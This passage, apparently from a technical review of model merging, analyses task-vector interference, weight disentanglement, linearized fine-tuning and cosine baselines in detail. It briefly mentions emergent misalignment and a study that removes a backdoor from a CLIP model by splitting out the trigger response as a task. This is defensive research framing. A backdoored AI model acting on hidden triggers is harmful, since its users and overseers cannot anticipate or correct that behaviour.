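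$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big(H\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\big) = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{c^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

The tail's amplitude is therefore $A = \frac{c^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$, where the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the simplest case, where the curvature in one weight doesn't depend on the others, $\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ is the sum of each weight's curvature times the variance of the changes to that weight. The terms left out of the expansion shrink faster than $1/k$.

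The floor is the loss of the average merge. Expanded around the base model, where the loss has slope $g$, it is approximately

$$L_\infty = L(\theta_0) + c\,g^\top\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\mu^\top H\mu$$

Because $\mu$ is an average of task vectors, the last term contains a product $\tau_i^\top H\tau_j$ for every pair of experts. The floor therefore includes some interference, and a reduction in that interference could in principle explain part of the floor's fall. This contribution is probably small, because the single-expert losses contain no such pairs and fell just as far.

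The derivation holds the model's size fixed, so it explains the $1/k$ but not the powers of $N$, which only describe the measured losses. The theory doesn't require $A$ to fall as models grow.

It also assumes an unlimited supply of experts, while the team had nine. There is only one way to choose all nine, so the choice can't vary at $k=9$. For draws from a pool of nine, the variance is proportional to $1/k - 1/9$ instead of $1/k$. The curve keeps its shape, but its fitted floor is below the loss of the nine-expert merge and is an extrapolation to experts that don't exist. The spread of the results fits a limited pool better than an unlimited one. At 32B, the standard deviation of the loss between DARE merges fell from 0.031 with one expert to 0.006 with eight, a factor of about 5. Independent draws would give a factor of 2.8, and draws from a pool of nine would give 8.

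The interpretation of $A$ in terms of the curvature at the base model is less well supported than the $1/k$ dependence. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) tested linear forecasts of how a fine-tuned model's outputs change as its weights move toward a merge. A fifth of the way to the merge, forecasts from the slopes at the fine-tuned model pointed in nearly the right direction, while forecasts from the slopes at the base model were close to orthogonal to the real change. At the merge, even the forecasts from the fine-tuned model missed accuracy on individual tasks by several points. The experiment tested predictions of outputs, not of average loss, but it suggests that properties measured at the base model can be poor predictors of what happens at the merge.

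### Different causes of a small tail

A small $A$ can have several causes, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose that the loss has a curvature of 7 in the first weight and 1 in the second, and that the population consists of two equally common experts. One changes both weights by +1 and the other changes both by −1. The mean change is zero and the variance is 1 in each weight, so with $c = 1$

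$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(7 \times 1 + 1 \times 1) = 4$$

Only one thing changes at a time in the table. Changing one weight by 1.41 moves the weights the same distance as changing both by 1.

| Case | First expert | Second expert | Curvatures | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 7, 1 | 4 |
| Shorter updates | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 7, 1 | 1 |
| Flatter loss | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1.75, 0.25 | 1 |
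| Updates avoid the steep direction | (0, 1.41) | (0, −1.41) | 7, 1 | 1 |
| Each expert has its own weight | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 7, 1 | 2 |
| Identical experts | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 7, 1 | 0 |

Shorter updates, a flatter loss and updates that avoid the steep direction each reduce $A$ from 4 to 1. A fit to the losses gives only the value of $A$, so it can't show which of the three caused the reduction. Only avoiding the steep direction is related to where the model stores what it learned. If larger models need smaller changes to learn a task, or have a flatter loss, they would have a smaller tail without storing anything differently.

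Experts that avoid the steep direction may still not be stored separately. In that row, both experts change the same weight, in opposite directions. $A$ is higher, at 2, when each expert changes a different weight. Identical experts have no tail, although their changes overlap completely. A small $\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ means that swapping one set of experts for another raises the loss only slightly on average. This can happen because the experts are separate, because they are alike, or because none of them moved very far.

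*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference by the variance between rescaled task vectors, which is close to using the diagonal of $\Sigma$ without $H$. Computing this takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7B model, but it treats a disagreement in a flat direction like one in a steep direction. The paper presents the measure as a proxy and notes that identical task vectors score zero however strongly they change the model.

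$\Sigma$ also depends on how the experts trained. Wang and colleagues gave every expert two passes through its data, and they expect the fitted values to change with the amount of training. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the effect of training length differs by size. At 0.8B, averaging experts trained for three times the reference length lost essentially all of the math performance. At 4B the decline was more gradual but still large, with the math score falling from 64.8% at a quarter of the reference length to 20.3% at five times the reference length. The paper attributes the damage to variance that overtraining adds. Training length can therefore distort comparisons of both tails and scores across sizes.

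A measure of interference needs to treat each task's loss separately and start from that task's own expert. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) builds its measure from these ingredients, namely the merged model's displacement from each expert and the curvature of that expert's task at that point. If expert $i$ sits at a minimum of its own loss, the loss that merging adds to its task is approximately

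$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_i)^\top H_i\,(\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_i)$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of task $i$ alone. Take the two experts that each have their own weight, and suppose that the first task's loss has a curvature of 7 in the first weight and none in the second. Adding both task vectors at full strength moves the model away from the first expert only in the second weight, so the first task loses nothing. Averaging them halves the first expert's change and adds 1.75 to its loss. All of that comes from dilution, and none of it from the other expert.

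## When two fine-tunes are separable in function

Loss is an imperfect guide to whether two task vectors are separable, because a model's average loss can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) defined separability in terms of outputs in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They called it weight disentanglement and introduced a way to measure how far a model departs from it.

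### The definition

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on the input $x$, and $D_i$ for the set of inputs that belong to task $i$. No input may belong to two tasks. The model is weight disentangled, with respect to $k$ tasks and their task vectors, if

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\tau_j\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x\in D_i\\[2pt] f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks}\end{cases}$$

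for every choice of the scaling factors $\alpha_j$ within some range.

For inputs from one of the tasks (the first line), the merged model gives the same output as a model with only that task's vector added at the same strength. For all other inputs (the second line), it gives the base model's output. For example, if the experts are for math and translation, the merged model answers a math problem as the math expert would, translates a sentence as the translation expert would, and responds to a request for a poem as the base model would.

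The second line matters more for containing misbehavior. With a single task vector, the first line is trivially true, and the second requires that fine-tuning change nothing outside its own task. Emergent misalignment violates that requirement even without merging.

Disentanglement depends on the base model, tasks, task vectors and scaling factors, so the same base model can have it for one pair of experts and lack it for another. It doesn't depend on how well the experts perform, since a merged model that exactly reproduces their wrong answers still satisfies the definition. The experts can also change the same weights, as long as their effects on outputs remain separate.

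The requirement that tasks not overlap is easy to meet with image datasets, since a photo of a car is not also a satellite picture. It is harder to meet with text because some inputs fall under two tasks. A math problem written in Turkish is an input for both a math expert and a Turkish expert, and the definition doesn't specify a correct output for it.

### The disentanglement error

Real models satisfy the definition only approximately. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the departure with the disentanglement error:

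$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t),\;f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

Each term compares a model containing one task vector with the model containing both, on inputs from that vector's task. For image classifiers, the distance is 0 if the two models choose the same label and 1 otherwise. If adding the second task vector changes the label on 12% of the first task's pictures, and adding the first changes it on 20% of the second task's, the error is 0.32 out of a maximum of 2.

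Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed this on a 20 by 20 grid, with both scaling factors running from −3 to 3, using 2,048 test pictures per dataset. In their heat maps of the results, light areas have low error. The center of each map is the base model, and the point (1, 1) is the base model with both task vectors added at full strength. Negative factors subtract a task vector. Along either axis, only one task vector is applied, so the map shows how much that vector alone changes the base model's labels on the other task.

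Every map is light at its center because the error is zero where nothing has been added. The extent of the light area matters, in particular whether it reaches (1, 1). The maps for CLIP, a family of image models pre-trained on captioned pictures, show low error in a small region around the base model and rising error once both factors exceed 1. This fits the common experience that merges work best with a scaling factor below 1.

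The error tests only the first line of the definition, because all the test pictures come from one of the two tasks. Two task vectors could have zero error and still change the model's behavior on all other inputs. The error also includes improvements as well as damage, so it would include the answers behind K2-Horizon's gain on search.

### Why linearity is not enough

An early explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change in proportion to the weights. To test it, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the base model:

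$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\tau)=f(x;\theta_0)+\tau^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ gives how fast the output on $x$ changes as each weight moves away from its base value. The linearized model keeps this gradient fixed as the weights move, although it changes in a real network. The linearized model is linear only in the weights and is still a complicated function of the input.

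Adding two task vectors to the linearized model gives

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2)=f(x;\theta_0)+\tau_1^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)+\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

The effect of $\tau_2$ is now the same whether or not $\tau_1$ is present, but it can still fall on the first task's inputs. For those inputs the definition allows only the first two terms, so the third has to be zero:

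$$\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0\quad\text{for every } x\in D_1$$

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, when the linear approximation holds, the two tasks are disentangled on their own inputs if and only if this condition and its counterpart for the other task both hold.

Take a model with two weights, and suppose the gradient of its output with respect to those weights is (2, 1) on every input of the first task. If the second task vector is (1, 0), adding it raises the first task's outputs by 2. If it is (1, −2), adding it changes both weights but leaves those outputs unchanged, because $2-2=0$. Separability in function therefore depends on how each task vector relates to the gradients on the other task's inputs, not on the angle between the two task vectors.

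Whether fine-tuning produces such task vectors depends on how similar the gradients of the two tasks are. When a linearized model trains on an example $x'$, its weights move along the gradient at $x'$. The output on another input $x$ then changes in proportion to the neural tangent kernel, $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$. If the kernel is close to zero whenever $x$ and $x'$ come from different tasks, training on one task barely affects the other.

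Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs of this in a CLIP model trained on aerial pictures. They broke the kernel into component functions, which had much more of their energy on aerial pictures than on photos of cars. This concentration was considerably weaker in a randomly initialized network. It is sufficient for disentanglement in the linearized model but not always necessary, because the effects of several components can cancel out on the other task.

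### Ordinary and linearized fine-tuning

The experiments used three CLIP models and the eight image tasks on which Ilharco and colleagues had introduced task arithmetic. Every expert trained for 2,000 steps with the same settings. In linearized fine-tuning, the team trained the linear approximation itself and used it for predictions, which takes two or three times as long as running the original network. The table shows average accuracy after adding all eight task vectors using the best common scaling factor. Normalized performance is in brackets.

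| Model | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning, merged | Linearized fine-tuning, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 (76.5) | 76.5 (85.4) |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 (80.0) | 81.3 (86.0) |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 85.1 (88.8) | 88.5 (93.5) |

Linearized fine-tuning gave better merges with all three models, and its error maps had larger light areas. The advantage was smallest for the largest model, at 3.4 points of accuracy.

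Putting the ordinary task vectors into the linear approximation without retraining separated the tasks better but lowered accuracy. On ViT-B/32, normalized performance rose from 76.5% to 81.9%, while accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't stay in the linear regime, and merging in the real network uses effects that the linear approximation misses.

Subtraction gives a rough check on the second line of the definition. The team subtracted each task vector as strongly as it could while the model kept 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general photo dataset that is not one of the eight tasks. Subtracting ordinary task vectors reduced accuracy on the target task to 24.0% on ViT-B/32 and 18.0% on ViT-L/14. Subtracting linearized ones reduced it to 10.9% and 7.9%, so they removed more of the target task under the same limit on lost ImageNet accuracy.

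### Models without pre-training

To find out where disentanglement comes from, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test on networks with the same architectures but random starting weights. The resulting experts learned much less than pre-trained ones, and the merged models retained none of what they had learned.

| Model | Random start | Experts, ordinary | Merged, ordinary | Experts, linearized | Merged, linearized |
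|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 5.5 | 27.8 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 24.7 | 4.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 5.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 24.8 | 6.1 |

The paper concludes that models acquire weight disentanglement in pre-training. The linearized columns are the most informative. The effects of the task vectors add up exactly in those models, so the merges must fail because each vector's effects spill over onto the other tasks' inputs. The error maps for a randomly initialized, non-linearized network also show high error throughout.

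The control doesn't isolate pre-training completely. A network that starts from random weights probably has to change them much more to learn a task, and longer task vectors interfere more in any nonlinear network. The experts were also weak. But the results show that size alone isn't sufficient, since the largest network failed as completely as the others.

*Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) tested whether the kind of pre-training matters. All the image models had a region of low error around the base model, including those never trained on text. CLIP had the least error. Two self-supervised models, trained on unlabeled images, had more error than models trained on labeled images.

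In the merging test, DINO, one of the self-supervised models, had a normalized performance of 90.9%. Its best scaling factor was zero, which means nothing was merged, so the score came entirely from the separate output layer the team had trained for each task on top of the unchanged base model.

### Training task vectors to be separable

Later work mostly tries to produce separable task vectors during fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) write that ordinary fine-tuning produces models that are better at their own tasks but have less disentangled task vectors, while linearized fine-tuning does the reverse. They propose applying ordinary fine-tuning only to the attention modules, which combine information from different positions in the input.

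Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty for effects on other tasks. In the linearized model, the average squared change that $\tau_2$ makes to the outputs on the first task is

$$\tau_2^\top G_1\tau_2,\qquad G_1=\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x\in D_1} J(x)^\top J(x)$$

where $J(x)$ collects the gradients of all the outputs on $x$, and $|D_1|$ is the number of examples. Keeping this number small during training pushes the effect toward zero on the other task's inputs, which is the part that linearity leaves open. $G_1$ has a row and a column for every weight, so the team stores a compressed approximation. The developers of separate experts can share these approximations without sharing their data.

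Their results include merges at full strength, with a scaling factor of 1. If the eight task vectors were separable up to that factor, adding them all would produce a model that exactly matches each expert's accuracy on that expert's task.

| Average accuracy, all scaling factors 1 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, nothing added | 48.4 | 55.4 | 65.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0 | 27.4 | 45.3 |
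| Linearized fine-tuning | 76.7 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Linearized fine-tuning with the penalty | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| Separate experts | 90.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 |

Merging all eight ordinary task vectors at full strength gives a model that performs worse than the untouched base model, even for the largest network. With the best common scaling factor, the same merges reach 73.5%, 77.0% and 84.5%, so much of their success depends on scaling down every task vector.

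Comparing linearized fine-tuning with and without the penalty gives the clearest evidence that linearity and separability are distinct. Both versions are exactly linear in the weights, but the penalty adds 9.1 points for ViT-B/32 and 3.6 for ViT-L/14. Porrello and colleagues also measured how much each task vector changed the linearized model's outputs on individual pictures. The changes on other tasks' pictures clustered near zero with the penalty, but without it, pictures from the vector's own task were much harder to distinguish from the rest.

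Training experts to be separable may make them somewhat worse at their tasks. On six language tasks with T5-base, a small text model, the merge with the penalty had an average score of 78.7 and a normalized performance of 98.9%, so it kept almost all of its experts' performance. But these figures imply that the experts trained with the penalty averaged about 80, compared with 85.9 for the separate experts reported alongside and 83.6 for one model trained on all six tasks.

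Expert accuracy falls further with OrthoReg, the method of Liu, Yin and colleagues, which pushes the columns of the change in each weight matrix toward right angles with each other. On ViT-B/32, it raised the normalized performance of ordinary merges from 77.6% to 93.9%, but their accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 73.4%. The implied accuracy of the experts fell from about 91% to 78%. On ViT-L/14, the normalized performance was 100.08%, which Liu, Yin and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference. However, the implied accuracy of the experts fell from about 94% to 88%, and a score above 100% means that the merged model's labels differ from the experts' on at least some pictures.

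Liu, Yin and colleagues also suggest why a base model might be disentangled. They define task-feature specialization as each task depending on different internal features of the network, and prove that it is sufficient for disentanglement. In the linearized model, a task vector that changes only its own task's features then has no effect on the other task's outputs. They also say that this specialization rarely holds in practice, because different tasks often share features.

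*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applies the same error map to an unwanted behavior, a backdoor in a CLIP ViT-B/32. It treats the response to the trigger as one task and normal classification as the other. Both task vectors come from a single fine-tune, whose weight change is split into an estimated trigger part and a remainder, so the setup differs from merging two experts that were trained separately.

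### Disentanglement error by model size

If larger models store fine-tuned behaviors more separately, disentanglement error should fall with size within a model family. Two papers have compared the error across sizes, both on image models with at most about 300 million weights. No published study appears to have made this comparison in a family of language models, which would test the claim directly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped the error for only one size of language model, T5-base, on movie-review sentiment and question answering, and found a region of low error around the base model.

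Their comparison by size uses the three CLIP models and one pair of tasks, recognizing textures and recognizing scenes. The area of low error grows from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14. The comparison is reasonably controlled because the fine-tuning settings were identical, but it is small, and the results are reported only as heat maps, without a number for each size.

The three models also come in only two sizes. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 each have about 86 million weights. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides a picture into, and smaller patches give it a more detailed view. The growth in the light area between those two models can't come from having more weights. It could come from better pre-trained features, which could also explain the further growth at ViT-L/14.

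The accuracy figures from Porrello and colleagues show a similar pattern. With ordinary fine-tuning and the best scaling factor, normalized performance rises from 80.4% to 82.9% to 89.7% across the three models. The merges kept 59%, 58% and 68% of the accuracy that fine-tuning added to the base model. By this second measure, the two smaller models are about the same, and only ViT-L/14 does better.

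Hazimeh and colleagues compared a ViT-B/16 with a ViT-L/16, which has about 300 million weights. Both had the same patch size and had trained on the same labeled pictures, ImageNet-21k. The larger model's error map was clearly better, but network size may not have been the only difference. The team chose learning rates by a search, so the two models may have trained at different rates. The pre-trained models also came from different releases, and only the smaller one's name includes a particular recipe of data augmentation and regularization. In the merging test on all eight tasks, the larger model had a small advantage, with 90.8% normalized performance against 89.3%.

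Both comparisons favor the claim about size, but the error can also fall because fine-tuning has less to change in a larger model. The CLIP experts improved on the base model by 42.5 points on ViT-B/32 and by 28.8 points on ViT-L/14. A fine-tune that changes fewer labels on its own task probably changes fewer on other tasks too. In a hypothetical case, a small model's task vector changes 50% of the labels on its own task and 20% on another, while a large model's changes 25% and 10%. The large model's error is half as large, but in both models the task vector changes 40% as many labels on the other task as on its own.

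Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest a related explanation. Fine-tuning a larger model spreads the change over more weights, so each weight changes less and the network stays closer to its linear approximation, where the tasks separate better. This would be real separability in function, but it would not require larger models to dedicate particular weight directions to each behavior. It might also disappear if longer or more intense fine-tuning moved the weights further.

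A proper test on language models would train the same experts at several sizes until they had learned their tasks equally well. It would then compare each expert's next-token probabilities with those of the merged model, with the task vectors added at full strength, on many pairs of tasks. Probabilities are better than chosen answers because a more confident model can keep the same answer through a larger disturbance. The test would also need to report how large an effect each task vector has on its own task. Adding inputs from outside both tasks would test the second line of the definition, which neither comparison by size has done. The measurement only requires running the models on test inputs, and the Qwen2.5 experts that Wang and colleagues trained would be a good starting point.

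## What the angle between task vectors shows

A near-right angle between two task vectors is weak evidence that a model stores the two fine-tunes separately. Large models produce such angles by chance, and task vectors at exact right angles can still interfere with each other in the merged model's behavior. Researchers often use the angle as a substitute for disentanglement error because they can compute it from the weights alone, whereas measuring the error requires running the merged model on inputs from each task.

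### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac{\tau_1^\top\tau_2}{\lVert\tau_1\rVert\,\lVert\tau_2\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two task vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so halving a task vector doesn't change its cosine with any other. Two experts' task vectors have a cosine of 0 if the experts change no weights in common, but also if they change all the same weights and their agreements and conflicts cancel, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

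Ilharco and colleagues found that their task vectors for different image tasks were mostly close to orthogonal, and speculated that this lets them be added with little interference. *CABS+* applies the same idea to larger models in its "knowledge decoupling" conjecture. The intuition rests on the fact that adding a task vector orthogonal to $\tau_1$ leaves the weights exactly as far along $\tau_1$ as before, but this doesn't determine what happens to the outputs.

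### The chance baseline

The cosine between two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis and scale the second vector to length 1, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$, and the root mean square of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives this as the expected value, but the expected value is zero because positive and negative cosines are equally likely.

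| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Typical distance from a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 35° |
| 768 | 0.036 | 2° |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 0.002° |
| 64 billion | 0.000004 | 0.0002° |

Task vectors therefore get closer to orthogonal simply because models get larger. If the cosines between them fell eightfold from a 1B model to a 64B model, that would only match the drop for random vectors. A cosine of 0.01 is about 300 times the chance value at 1B and 2,500 times at 64B, so each cosine needs to be compared with the chance value for its own model.

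Even small models have more than enough dimensions for the task vectors of eight experts to be orthogonal to one another. A space with a billion dimensions can hold a billion mutually orthogonal vectors, and more if the angles only have to be close to 90°.

The figures in the table apply when fine-tuning spreads its changes evenly over all the weights. If it confined them to 10 million weights out of a billion, the chance value would be 0.0003, ten times higher. To get a fairer baseline, one can repeatedly flip the signs of one task vector's entries at random and recompute the cosine. This keeps the size of every change but removes any systematic agreement in direction.

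Liu, Yin and colleagues make a claim that shows why the baseline matters. They measured the angles between the columns of each weight matrix in a pre-trained ViT-B/16 and found a sharp peak at 90° in nearly every layer. They take this as a sign of task-feature specialization, their proposed cause of disentanglement, and support it with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{specialization}\mid\text{orthogonal columns})=\frac{P(\text{specialization})}{P(\text{orthogonal columns})}$$

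Orthogonal columns are weak evidence here because a network with random weights would show much the same peak. Many of these columns have 768 entries, and random columns of that length are typically within about 2° of a right angle. The overall probability of observing orthogonal columns, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule, is therefore close to 1, so the observation barely changes the probability of the hypothesis.

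Training can overcome the tendency toward right angles. Luisto compared the vectors that language models use to represent word fragments. In the smallest GPT-2, where these vectors have 768 entries, the average cosine between them was 0.27, more than seven times the chance value.

### Orthogonal vectors that interfere

A model with two weights is enough to show that the angle between task vectors is different from the interference between tasks. Let the model's output be $f(x)=w\cdot x$. Task A has the single input $a=(1,0)$, and task B has the single input $b=(1,1)$. Adding a task vector $\tau$ to the weights changes the output on $x$ by $\tau\cdot x$.

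| A's task vector | B's task vector | Cosine | Effect of A's vector on $b$ | Effect of B's vector on $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 1) | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the task vectors are orthogonal, yet A's vector changes the output on $b$ as much as B's does. In the middle row, they are 135° apart, and neither changes the output on the other task's input. As in the linearized model, interference depends on the angle between each task vector and the gradients on the other task's inputs. Here, those gradients are the inputs themselves.

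Plain gradient descent would produce the bottom row, because training on a single input moves the weights along that input's gradient. Here a nonzero cosine does go with interference. Liu, Yin and colleagues base their argument for orthogonality on this case. Their proof assumes that the gradients on a task's inputs all point in nearly the same direction, and that the loss weights each example's gradient about equally. The task vector then points along those gradients, so the angle between two task vectors can be used in place of the angle between one task vector and the other task's gradients.

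The substitution fails when a task's inputs have different gradients. Suppose task A now has two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and training raises the output on both equally. The two contributions add up to a task vector along (1, 0). Task B has the single input (0, 1) and the task vector (0, 1). B's vector raises the output on A's first input by 1 and lowers it on the second by 1. The cosine between the task vectors is zero because these effects cancel, even though both of A's outputs change. Classification tasks are likely to resemble this case, since examples with different labels need different changes.

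The same problem appears in general form in linearized fine-tuning, where each task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients on its training inputs. The dot product of two task vectors is then a weighted sum of neural tangent kernel values between the tasks:

$$\tau_A^\top\tau_B=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\alpha_i\,\beta_k\;\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x_k;\theta_0)$$

Here $x_i$ are A's training inputs, $x_k$ are B's, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_k$ are the weights. A kernel near zero for every pair of inputs keeps the tasks from interfering, and it also makes every term in the sum near zero, so the task vectors are orthogonal. Liu, Yin and colleagues use this to argue that linearized fine-tuning works by making task vectors orthogonal. But orthogonal task vectors don't imply a near-zero kernel, because nonzero terms can sum to zero.

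### Angles between real fine-tunes

Cosines between real task vectors carry some information about the tasks, because related tasks seem to move the weights in similar directions. Among the eight image tasks of Ilharco and colleagues, the largest cosines were between three tasks that involve reading digits (handwritten numbers, house numbers and traffic signs) and between two satellite-image tasks. The direction of a task vector also settles early in fine-tuning, so cosines probably depend less on training length than distances in weight space do.

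Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted random vectors with the same size in each layer as a task vector. On the largest CLIP model, this lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 60.9%, while subtracting the real task vectors lowered it to 19.0%. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given direction and has little effect on any particular behavior. Training selects task vectors for their effect on outputs, so the weak effects of random vectors are a poor guide to how two task vectors will interact.

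Ilharco and colleagues described CLIP task vectors as close to orthogonal, but Liu, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on the same eight tasks and reported high cosine similarity for several pairs. The two groups' training runs may have differed, and without a baseline there is no agreed point at which a cosine counts as high.

Large cosines between task vectors can come from the training order as well as from related tasks. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8B Qwen3 model on math, search, online customer service and instruction following in turn. They compared the total weight change from the base model after each stage.

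| Cosine | Search | Customer service | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Search | | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Customer service | | | 0.98 |

The task vectors for customer service and instruction following have a cosine of 0.98, but only because the later checkpoint contains everything the earlier one had learned. If the last stage's own change was at right angles to all the earlier ones, it was about a fifth as long as their sum. *ACLArena* then isolated the change that reinforcement learning made in each stage. No two of these changes had a cosine above 0.004 in absolute value, which is small but up to 360 times what chance would give if all 8 billion weights had changed evenly.

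The near-orthogonal changes still affected each other's tasks. The instruction-following stage used only reinforcement learning, so its whole change is one of the isolated ones. It raised the score on a search test to 33.5, after customer-service training had lowered that score from 45.2 to 14.6. It also raised the math score from 6.0 to 10.2 and lowered the customer-service score from 34.0 to 29.6. Unlike the math stage, the search and customer-service stages also had a supervised phase, which the isolated changes leave out, so some of these effects could involve directions that the small cosines don't cover.

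Averaging these four checkpoints with equal weights also reduced math performance. The merged model scored 12.9 on math, compared with 25.8 right after the math stage and 6.5 for the base model, so it kept a third of the gain. Dilution can't account for the loss, because all four checkpoints contain the math stage's change and averaging leaves it at full strength.

Near-orthogonality between task vectors is compatible with tasks conflicting or not conflicting. *ACLArena* cites it as evidence that different tasks have distinct and "potentially conflicting" effects, while Ilharco and colleagues used it to explain why task vectors don't conflict.

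### Training for right angles

The best evidence that the angle matters comes from OrthoReg, the method of Liu, Yin and colleagues. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, summed over the network's linear layers:

$$\sum_{l}\big\lVert(\Delta W^{(l)})^\top\Delta W^{(l)}-I\big\rVert_F^2$$

$\Delta W^{(l)}$ is the change to layer $l$'s weight matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of the change are orthogonal and have length 1. It is computed separately for each expert, but the cosines between different experts' task vectors still fell. The table shows average accuracy after merging eight experts, without and with the penalty.

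| Fine-tuning method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 → 73.4 | 75.4 → 77.7 | 84.1 → 88.2 |
| Linearized | 74.7 → 76.4 | 79.0 → 79.9 | 86.2 → 87.5 |
| Attention modules only | 78.1 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 83.4 | 87.8 → 90.4 |
| LoRA on attention modules | 73.8 → 76.0 | 75.5 → 79.7 | 87.0 → 89.2 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. The LoRA gains are the most convincing. With ordinary and attention-only fine-tuning, the penalty made the individual experts noticeably weaker, which alone can reduce interference. With LoRA, the experts' accuracy, inferred from the reported normalized performance, was about the same with and without the penalty (roughly 88%, 91% and 93% on the three models), and the merges still improved by 2 to 4 points. On ViT-B/16, the accuracy of the LoRA merges also rose steadily as the penalty became stronger.

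The penalty also improved subtraction. With the same 95% limit on ImageNet accuracy that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used, subtracting LoRA task vectors from ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy on the target tasks to 22.2% without the penalty and 13.9% with it.

Besides changing the angle, the penalty pulls every column toward length 1, which can shorten or lengthen a task vector. It also spreads the change evenly over many directions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may concentrate it in a few directions that several tasks use. Any of these changes could improve a merge.

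The theory behind the method doesn't single out the angle either. It models the experts' changes as independent random matrices with orthonormal columns (orthogonal columns of length 1). The typical cosine between two such matrices is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries, the same as for random vectors without this structure. This undercuts the theory's claim that these matrices are unusually likely to be nearly orthogonal to each other. The assumption of independence already gives near-orthogonality, so the smaller cosines in the experiments need another explanation.

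### Directions that many fine-tunes share

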